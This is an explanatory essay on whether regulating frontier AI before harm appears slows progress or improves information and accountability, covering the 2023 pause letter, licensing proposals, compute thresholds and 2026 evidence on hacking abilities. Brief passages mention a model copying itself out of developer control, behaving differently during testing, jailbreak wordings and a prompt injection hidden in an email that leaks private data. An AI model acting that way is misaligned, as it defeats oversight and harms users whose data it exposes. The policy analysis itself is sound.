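# Regulating Frontier AI Before Harm Appears: Does It Slow Progress or Improve Information and Accountability?

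## What was proposed in 2023, and what counts as acting early

Frontier AI regulation means the rules, proposed or in force, for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many are pre-emptive, meaning they bind developers before a given harm has occurred. They entered mainstream politics in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Supporters said governments knew too little about what AI laboratories were building and lacked the power to intervene if something went wrong. Critics expected the rules to slow useful work, close off open research and entrench a few large companies.

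### Frontier models and the cost of training them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time that might have dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes models that only might have these abilities because many of the precautions it proposes come before anyone knows whether a particular model does. It excludes narrow systems, even a program that searches for poisonous molecules, and acknowledges that the definition is too imprecise to put into law.

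Training such a model takes an enormous amount of calculation. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computers run text through it, compare its prediction of the next word or part of a word with what follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words and parts of words, so the total calculation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

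Researchers count that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest known total, at about 940 septillion operations (9.4 × 10²⁶), according to Our World in Data. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the top seven models in that ranking. The ranking is incomplete because about half of the notable models in the underlying database, including many of the newest, have no figure. When a developer publishes nothing, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* estimates the total where possible from other evidence, such as the hardware and how heavily the developer used it.

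Training costs rise with the amount of computation. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, counts only hardware and energy and estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. A laboratory also needs computing power for experiments and for serving its customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculated that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals,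 spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

### The letter, the hearing and the summer

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dates its open letter to 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had come out that month. According to the text reposted in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), they wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, enforced by outside auditors, so that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable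 doubt".

The request allowed existing products to stay on the market and research on less powerful systems to continue. FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a limit on the computation used in a training run could define "more powerful than GPT-4". The letter also proposed that governments establish new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. FLI conceded that these measures would take longer than six months.

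FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Both signed it, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, a few of which turned out to be false. A year later, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, gave the total as more than 30,000. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* reported in the first days that few people in the industry expected anyone to stop. By 30 May, Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

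By then attention had moved to licences. On 16 May a US Senate subcommittee heard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alongside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. When a senator demanded specific rules, Altman proposed three. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, the first was a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke the rules. Second, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. Third, experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the model. Altman wanted small companies, academic researchers and open-source projects exempted from licensing. He also disagreed with the letter's framing, because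 he thought a developer should stop when it finds something it does not understand, regardless of the date.

Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was looser because he asked for "licensing or registration requirements", and registration can mean little more than filling in a form. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon called for licensing too. In July, Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed standards, reporting duties and possible licences. Altman was less enthusiastic when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

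### From promises to a pause

The 2023 proposals range from very light to very heavy regulation. The most important differences for a developer are what it must do and when in a model's life it must do it.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep promises it has chosen to make, for example to test for dangerous abilities | Whenever it promised to |
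| Disclosure rule | Publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents, without waiting for an answer | Usually around release, and soon after an incident |
| Mandatory testing and audit | Run required tests and let outsiders check the work | Before release, then at intervals |
| Licence for release | Show a regulator that the finished model meets a standard, and hold it back until the regulator agrees | Between training and release |
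| Licence for training | Get permission for the training run itself | Before training starts |
| Pause | Stop training above a set level | At once, until a date or until developers meet a condition |

A developer needs permission to go ahead under a licence. Disclosure rules and audit requirements let a developer that meets them proceed without anyone's consent. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, calls a licence first of all "an act of exclusion", which then imposes duties on whoever holds one. The distinction can blur in practice, since a test with a pass mark, such as Altman proposed, works as a release licence even if it is called something else. Marcus explicitly asked for a release licence, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before offering a model to a hundred million people, a developer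 would have to argue to outside scientists that its benefits outweigh its harms. Marcus told the senators that he had signed the pause letter "spiritually, not literally", and that release was what should be held back.

A pause is less selective than a training licence because it stops careful and careless developers alike, while each licence applicant can win approval on its own evidence. The order in the table is only a rough guide to burden, since a small firm might find a long annual report more burdensome than a licence it can get quickly.

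### Deciding who is covered: compute thresholds

Each of these rules needs a boundary so that it doesn't apply to every student project. Altman told the senators that the easiest boundary to draw would be a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. But he preferred a boundary based on capability, such as whether a model can help create new biological agents.

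Legislators mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. The European threshold is close to the one in the FLI letter. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP went into training Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which needed about as much compute as GPT-4. European law therefore requires assessments and reports for a model slightly beyond GPT-4, while the letter's proposal would have halted its training.

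Proposals for international agreements vary far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. In the four that give figures, the threshold at which training becomes illegal ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On current estimates, GPT-6 Astra would be illegal under two of these four and allowed under the other two, subject to a licence or monitoring.

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace, raising the European threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend, would offset about seventeen months of growth.

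*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as easy to measure but "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", so it is better suited to picking out models that deserve a closer look than to deciding whether one is safe. A developer can also improve a model's abilities after training, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then take 10²⁴. Neither the European nor the American threshold counts this extra computation, and both regimes rely on the developer's own compute figure, with no independent technical check.

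### Before harm and after it

Drug approval is a familiar example of pre-emptive regulation. A company must test a new medicine and persuade a regulator that it is safe and effective before selling it. Toasters are regulated mostly after the fact. A company can generally sell a new model without asking a regulator first, and a buyer injured when it catches fire can sue under product liability law. Drug approval makes the company produce the evidence, but patients wait while it does. Product liability avoids that delay, but buyers bear the risk of injury and, if hurt, have to prove what caused it.

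Liability works partly before harm occurs, because a company that expects a lawsuit takes more care. Senator Josh Hawley relied on this effect at the May hearing. He distrusted agencies because he thought the industries they oversee usually end up controlling them, and he asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps in covering AI, though he did not want to give up litigation altogether. Agency regulation and lawsuits can coexist, as they do for medicines.

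A rule is pre-emptive if its duties begin before harm appears, regardless of how severe they are. A pre-emptive rule can be as mild as a requirement to publish a safety plan, and even a ban, which is about the most severe form of regulation, is not pre-emptive if it follows a disaster.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why it is hard to choose when to regulate a technology. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which change to make. Once the effects are plain, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission that thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. He advised preferring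 decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to check them for mistakes. Altman allowed for some of this when he said that any compute threshold would have to go up or down as algorithms improved.

### Four questions in one

Arguments about early rules tend to combine four questions that can have different answers. The first is how much a rule delays new models, research and useful products, and whose work it delays. The second is whether the rule improves information, particularly regulatory visibility, which is how much a government knows about what developers are building and what their models can do. The third is whether the rule makes developers accountable, since a company can publish everything it knows without answering to anyone who can penalise it. The fourth is when to introduce the rule, because even a sound rule can come too early or too late.

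The people at the May 2023 hearing differed over how and when to regulate AI. Montgomery doubted that AI needed its own agency, but wanted companies to disclose their training data and how their models perform. Hawley wanted accountability through the courts. Marcus wanted to slow mass release while letting research continue. Altman, who supported licensing, told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need it. He wanted it for the far more powerful systems he expected to follow, and was not sure how long those would take.

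## The case for acting before harm appears

Two months after the hearing, Anderljung and colleagues gave the fullest defence of preparing to license future models. They saw no sign that any model then in use posed a severe risk to public safety, but they wanted to prepare rules for future models that could do so much harm that compensation or punishment afterwards would not be enough. Not all of the 24 authors endorsed every claim.

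### Why a lawsuit could come too late

The argument for regulating frontier AI before harm appears starts from three problems: dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, preventing misuse of a released model is hard, and models can spread beyond anyone's control.

Frontier models gain unexpected abilities partly because of how developers train them. With more computation, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but a particular skill can be almost absent in one model and strong in the next. Researchers saw this with unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others dispute how sudden the jumps are. Even without jumps, a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test. Users can also add to its abilities after release, for instance by connecting it to a search engine or calculator.

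The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent harms a company cannot foresee. A developer that doesn't know its model could help design a pathogen is unlikely to guard against that use. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care, would give the developer a reason to look for such abilities. But the damages from a pandemic would exceed what any company could pay, so even strict liability would be too weak a deterrent.

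Misuse is hard to prevent because developers cannot see what a user intends. A model that writes persuasive text can help with an office memo or a propaganda campaign, and nearly any attempt to block the bad use also interferes with the good one. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send them the owner's private data. A court could hold the attacker responsible, but criminals and hostile governments are often out of reach, and the developer can argue that somebody deliberately broke its safeguards.

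Models spread easily because a trained model costs far less to run than to create. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Thieves could also steal a model before its developer releases it. A court can make a company pay or stop distributing a model, but it cannot get the copies back. Anderljung and colleagues still called open release an important public good, since it lets academics study large models and helps the public hold developers to account. They suggested delaying open release of the most dangerous models, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the manufacturer has had time to fix it.

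The problems are worse together. If a developer publishes a model without noticing a dangerous ability, the ability may go undiscovered until it first causes serious harm, when millions of people already have copies.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments begin with safety standards. A developer would test its model during and immediately after training for dangerous abilities and for whether it reliably does what the developer intends. Outside experts would also test the model, and the results would determine how the developer could release it. A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions would face no extra restrictions. An assistant that can help create vaccines, but can also predict which pathogens would evade them, might be available only to customers whose identity the developer had checked. If an assistant could design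 a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer would have to withhold it and should consider deleting it. After release, developers would run a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months, because new techniques might have made the model more dangerous.

Regulators need information about how companies develop and use frontier AI to write and update such standards. Companies could disclose it voluntarily, or the law could require them to report it, along with serious accidents. Regulators or independent auditors could inspect companies' practices, and legal protection for whistleblowers would let employees report dangers their employer had not disclosed. Thieves and foreign governments would also want this information, so regulators should collect only what they need and share it with few people.

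The remaining task is to make developers comply. A supervisory authority could publicly name companies that break the rules, fine them or, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. Those penalties come after a violation, whereas requiring a licence for release lets a regulator prevent one. The paper also considers licences for training, because a thief might steal a model before release, a company's own staff may use it for months beforehand, and some models might never go on sale. A training licence could require strong protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. American law already treats some dangerous research this way, requiring most people who hold certain pathogens and toxins to register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections.

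"Frontier AI Regulation" did not call for licensing yet. It reserved licensing for activities where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter rules looked inadequate, and said that licensing the models of 2023 could impose excessive burdens. Premature rules could "ossify", fixing requirements in law while researchers were still learning how to test models. They could also burden research on AI reliability and safety, worsening the dangers they were meant to reduce. A regulator without enough expertise might depend on the companies it oversees, which raises the risk of regulatory capture. Licences could also concentrate power in the companies that obtain them, an objection that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard developed in his reply to the paper.

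The scheme might also fail if companies moved to countries with looser rules, or if training a frontier model became cheap enough for millions of people. In the second case, there would be too many developers to supervise, and governments would do better to defend against dangerous uses.

### Why promises were not enough

Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary standards were a useful start, since companies could try out practices that might later become law. They doubted that the standards would be enough but argued the point only briefly. Their underlying reason was that a developer gets the profits from a new model while the rest of society bears much of the harm if something goes wrong.

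Competition makes restraint harder still. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with early signatories of the pause letter. One of them, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, thought companies were unlikely to stop, partly because none trusted its rivals to do the same. Another, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave "some cover" to companies that wanted to be cautious.

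Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, and they spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the fears of catastrophe expressed in the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement, backed by industry leaders, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected to companies releasing products they did not understand, which he called "bad engineering", and to the treatment of poorly paid content moderators. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, worried about jobs and political influence and did not want OpenAI to stop its work. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, did fear extinction and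 thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

All the respondents wanted some regulation, though they disagreed about how strict it should be. The sample is small and includes only people who chose to reply, so it is weak evidence of how common each view was. But it shows that someone could support early action without expecting AI to destroy humanity.

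### Putting the burden of proof on developers

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made a stronger version of the case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. The 25 authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and some of the most cited researchers in AI. They thought being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, since AI might improve suddenly and new institutions take time to build.

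They also worried that testing can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because the model may show the ability in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. A model might even behave differently during testing. They therefore rejected the assumption that a powerful model is safe until proven otherwise, and argued that developers should produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Governments would set the limits and employ experts to check the argument.

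Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to see far more than the reports companies were then sending them shortly before release. Outside auditors would work on site from the start of development, where they could examine a model's inner workings and train it further to see what it could be made to do. Regulators would also monitor the use of supercomputers. The strictest requirements would take effect automatically when models reached certain abilities, and relax if progress slowed. The proposal also called for governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

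Their plan would still hold developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including foreseeable harm from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they could not predict. This partly closes the gap left by unexpected abilities, because ignorance would no longer be a good excuse, but liability cannot recall a model that has already spread.

### What has happened since

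The dangerous abilities that Anderljung and colleagues listed were helping with biological or chemical weapons, evading human control, producing highly persuasive disinformation, and hacking on a catastrophic scale. As of 2026, the evidence is clearest for hacking.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's staff had seen the model find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs, called exploits, to take advantage of them. Engineers without security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a working one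 by morning. In one experiment, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which is consistent with the 2023 argument about unexpected abilities.

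Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. The British government had its own evidence because its AI Security Institute had early access to the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that testers estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network.

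Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. From about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months). The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded far more serious flaws after the model arrived, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to use it, so some of the increase may reflect a more expensive search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

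The evidence is weaker for the other dangers. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though that falls well short of showing that they would. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible", given its precautions. Anthropic also considered the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions very low, though higher than for earlier models.

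The supporters of early action were right to worry about hacking, although a list of broad dangers without dates is a weak forecast. The episode was only partly a surprise. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025. The AI Security Institute had been tracking them since 2023. A government that regularly tested new models could have roughly predicted how these abilities would develop, even if it misjudged the month. The episode did not test whether liability would have come too late, because nobody knows how much damage a general release would have done.

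The most straightforward evidence concerns the spread of models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, compared the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the leading closed models. In November 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's model, which was released in June. Anyone can now download a model with that level of hacking ability and remove its safeguards.

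### Does the argument lead to licences?

This gives governments good reasons to want more information. It may also justify licences, but that is less certain and depends on which problem a licence is meant to solve.

The argument from unexpected abilities partly undermines licensing. A regulator deciding on applications needs a test it can trust and some idea of what counts as passing, and it lacks both if nobody can reliably rule out dangerous abilities. Safety cases require the developer to show that a model is safe, but officials still have to judge the result. A strict regulator might refuse almost every frontier model, while a lenient one might accept a well-written argument it couldn't check. By contrast, test results and incident reports are useful even when incomplete.

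Addressing misuse after release mainly requires monitoring and the power to order a fix or a withdrawal. A regulator can have that power without approving every model in advance.

The case for permission is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's parameters, because a report on release day comes too late if the model turns out to be dangerous. Even then, a national licence has limited reach, since neither Britain nor the United States could have refused Moonshot AI a licence to publish its model in China. Anderljung and colleagues suggested dealing with foreign developers by regulating which models people in a country may use, but that would be difficult to enforce once anyone can download a copy. A licence might still delay the spread of a dangerous ability by several months, giving defenders time to repair their software. Anthropic hoped to gain this kind of head start by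 restricting Mythos Preview, though it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected cheap models with powerful hacking abilities to arrive soon anyway.

The handling of Mythos Preview also supports visibility more than licensing. A government institute tested the model and published its findings without any power to grant or refuse a licence. Anthropic chose to limit access and noted that its own safety policy had not required it to. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that the public was relying on one company's good judgement, and that a less careful developer might have released the model. That is a strong argument for letting a government block a particular release when tests reveal a serious danger, but a weaker one for making every frontier developer wait for permission.

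Anderljung and colleagues wanted evidence that AI could cause large-scale harm before any licensing was introduced. Mythos Preview is arguably such evidence, at least for hacking. Because Anthropic held the model back voluntarily, nobody found out whether rules lighter than licensing would have been enough.

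## The case that early rules slow progress and close off knowledge

Critics objected to licensing within weeks of the Senate hearing, for quite different reasons. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thought regulation would delay an enormous gain in wealth and health and hand the industry to a few large companies. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, was less concerned with speed and feared that rules meant to make powerful models safe would keep them from nearly everyone.

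### What delay could cost

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that human intelligence produced the science, medicine and energy that lifted people out of subsistence farming, and he expects AI to add to that intelligence in almost every occupation. He imagines a patient tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist. He also makes the familiar economic argument that better technology lets businesses produce more from the same inputs, which lowers prices. Customers spend what they save on other things, which creates new industries and jobs, and wages rise because each worker produces more. On this view, a rule that slows AI delays all of these benefits.

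In a manifesto that October, Andreessen claimed that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Setting aside the accusation of murder, the argument that slowing AI leads to deaths is a serious one. If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year and a rule delays it by six months, about 5,000 people would die because of the delay. Nobody can identify these people, whereas the victims of a dangerous product are easy to find, so regulators may be too cautious. But applying this calculation to AI assumes that delaying a model delays the treatment by just as long. New medicines also need laboratory work and trials, and an existing model may already be good enough for the research. Fortune responded by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and whether the argument considered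 the lives AI might end. The first question overlooks that a limit on general-purpose models would also affect the ones scientists use. The second is fair, because a count of lives lost to delay has to include the lives saved by it.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a more commercial version of the argument in June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that a laboratory earns back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and prices fall, so each week spent waiting for officials is expensive. He added that companies are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and would not build them to serve a hundred customers chosen by the government.

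Ball wrote this as the American government was starting to influence who could use new models. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give officials up to thirty days' access to a model before release. Participation was voluntary, but Sen reports in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used the order to shape the release terms of two leading models. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers these and other steps together a de facto licensing system, although the order explicitly says it does not create one. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that officials who can approve or block models would probably punish companies they dislike.

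Ball's point about timing depends on whether competitors also have to wait. If a review delays every competitor equally, a laboratory's profitable months start later but last about as long. The loss is much greater if officials delay one company but not its rivals, or if foreign competitors face no review. The argument is therefore strongest against slow, case-by-case approval and has little force against a duty to publish test results on release day.

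### Who gains from the alarm

Andreessen also suspected that some companies wanted regulation for their own benefit. He used a comparison from economics to Prohibition, when devout Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. In AI, the "Baptists" sincerely fear disaster, while the "Bootleggers" are chief executives who would profit if licences kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the Bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and after which those banks grew larger. The example is weak because the banks may have grown for other reasons.

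Andreessen had a financial interest in AI. His firm, a16z, published the essay, and TIME reported that the firm had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. The critic Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, complained that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except his own. Jacobs also found it inconsistent that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but merely mathematics and code when dismissing its dangers.

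Andreessen accepted that motives do not settle the question. He called the fear of extinction unscientific because the people who held it offered no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would recognise the danger zone. That was a reasonable complaint in 2023, but developers have since defined danger zones for particular abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Outsiders can test such a claim, though it does not show that AI could cause extinction.

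He agreed that AI would help criminals and hostile governments, but argued that hacking and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that governments and companies should use AI to defend against them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, makes a similar case for defence. It describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI could help people repair software before attackers get equally good tools. But it also asks governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers, which is compatible with using AI for defence.

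Andreessen worried most about China achieving dominance in AI. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could and open-source AI to spread without legal barriers. Those aims conflict somewhat, because Chinese developers can download American open models and learn from them. But the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so an American ban on open release would mainly remove the American ones.

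### Why Howard thought safety rules would concentrate power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replies to a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who gave it to Howard before publication. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote that paper, helped him strengthen the criticism. Howard's title alludes to the Enlightenment, which he credits with spreading education and the vote beyond a small elite.

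He begins with the fact that frontier models are general-purpose tools. Nobody can build a computer that can send letters but not blackmail threats. The same is true of a model, and anyone who has its parameters can train it further for purposes its developer never considered. A developer that must guarantee a model's safety therefore cannot release the parameters. The public gets a narrow service, such as a chat window, and the company decides what the service will do.

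People inside the company keep the full model. They can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build a better one, which extends their lead over everyone outside. They also know more about it than the officials supervising them. Howard thinks licensing would make this worse because newcomers would need permission to compete. The licensing board would decide who could build the world's most powerful technology, and people who wanted power would try to control the board.

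Howard expects people who are denied full access to AI models to fight for it. A trained model is a file of numbers that a thief can obtain through bribery or blackmail. Governments and large companies could build their own, since training GPT-4 cost perhaps $100 million. Criminals and rich organisations would soon have full models, while law-abiding people could still use only a chat window. Closing these routes would require much harsher controls. For example, volunteers might train a model by linking their gaming computers over the internet, so enforcing a limit on training could mean monitoring personal computers everywhere.

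Howard would rather give everyone access, because most people are not malicious and many more would use the models to find and counter threats than to cause harm. He compares this with open-source software, which runs most websites and which anyone can inspect and change. Computer security experts also distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on keeping a system's design secret.

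### Where the argument holds

Howard's argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. If progress stalls, he thinks the regulations would be unnecessary and might help some companies capture a valuable market, but "we can live with that". He worries that AI will become the most powerful technology in history, which would make a monopoly on it intolerable. He leaves out the cases in between. A hacker can do serious damage with the models of 2026, but owning one does not make a company stronger than a state. Delaying their open release by six months would hinder researchers somewhat without creating a new ruling class.

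Howard also concludes too quickly that, because safety can't be guaranteed, regulation must close off access. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reduce risk, and their proposal would have left developers free to release many models. Rules that require testing, published results or accident reports can leave access unchanged. Howard's argument is stronger against the safety cases that Bengio and colleagues later proposed, because a developer can hardly show that an open-weight model will stay within strict limits when any user can retrain it.

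Whether wide access makes people safer depends on how quickly defenders can act. Howard argues that if AI can identify a weakness for an attacker, it can do the same for a defender. But finding a flaw is much quicker than repairing it everywhere. Hospitals may take months to replace old software, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't done so. Anthropic tried to address this delay by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. That supports Howard's belief that defenders need powerful models, but it also let one company decide who counted as a defender, which is the kind of power he warned about.

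Howard thought there was plenty of time to find better rules, citing two forecasters who put the chance of "transformative" general AI by 2043 below 1%. The forecasters may still be right, but dangerous hacking abilities arrived within three years, long before AI could do everything people can.

### Regulating use instead of development

Howard would instead regulate how people use models and leave development alone. He defines development as training a model, and use as beginning when someone builds the model into a system that can affect the world, such as one that helps treat patients. The law already handles many general-purpose tools this way. For example, someone who commits fraud with a computer is liable, while the manufacturer usually isn't unless it was negligent or contributed directly.

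He would add a requirement that anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure disclose it, with safety checks and audits before the riskiest connections. Developers might have to describe how they built their models and what data they used, much as food companies print nutrition labels. He would also have governments secure the equipment needed to carry out an attack. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, protecting every such printer would be a big job but far less intrusive than controlling the world's computers.

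Howard is not against all pre-emptive regulation, since his audits would take place before anyone was hurt. His approach also has the practical advantage that a medical regulator can examine what a hospital asks an AI system to do and who checks its answers. The system's safety in the hospital depends on both, so testing the model alone could not establish it.

Regulating use is weak against malicious users, who will not disclose anything. Someone who downloads a model to attack a water company is already planning to break the law. Rules on use then offer little more than a chance of catching the attacker, and safety depends on how well the company has protected itself. Howard accepts that fixing security weaknesses might be difficult. Unless governments fund and require that work, his plan leaves the public exposed.

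### Can licensing be both unenforceable and stifling?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing would fail because malicious developers can ignore the requirement to get a licence (*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, AI as Normal Technology). The government would have to find these developers, probably by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power. But the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve, so the government would have to watch more and more people.

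Between 2012 and 2019, training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper. If costs continued to fall at that rate, a model that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $10 million after a little over four years and $1 million after eight and a half. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of training Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, which took 384 chips 60 days. Renting those chips at the hourly prices of the time, $1.44 to $4.10 each, would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put the likely cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

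Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain "a few years" at most. It would also leave thousands of products dependent on a handful of models. A security flaw in one model could then expose every product built on it. If every employer used the same model to screen job applicants, a person rejected by one might be rejected by all. A few companies would have great influence over what people could say and came to believe. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and test advanced models instead.

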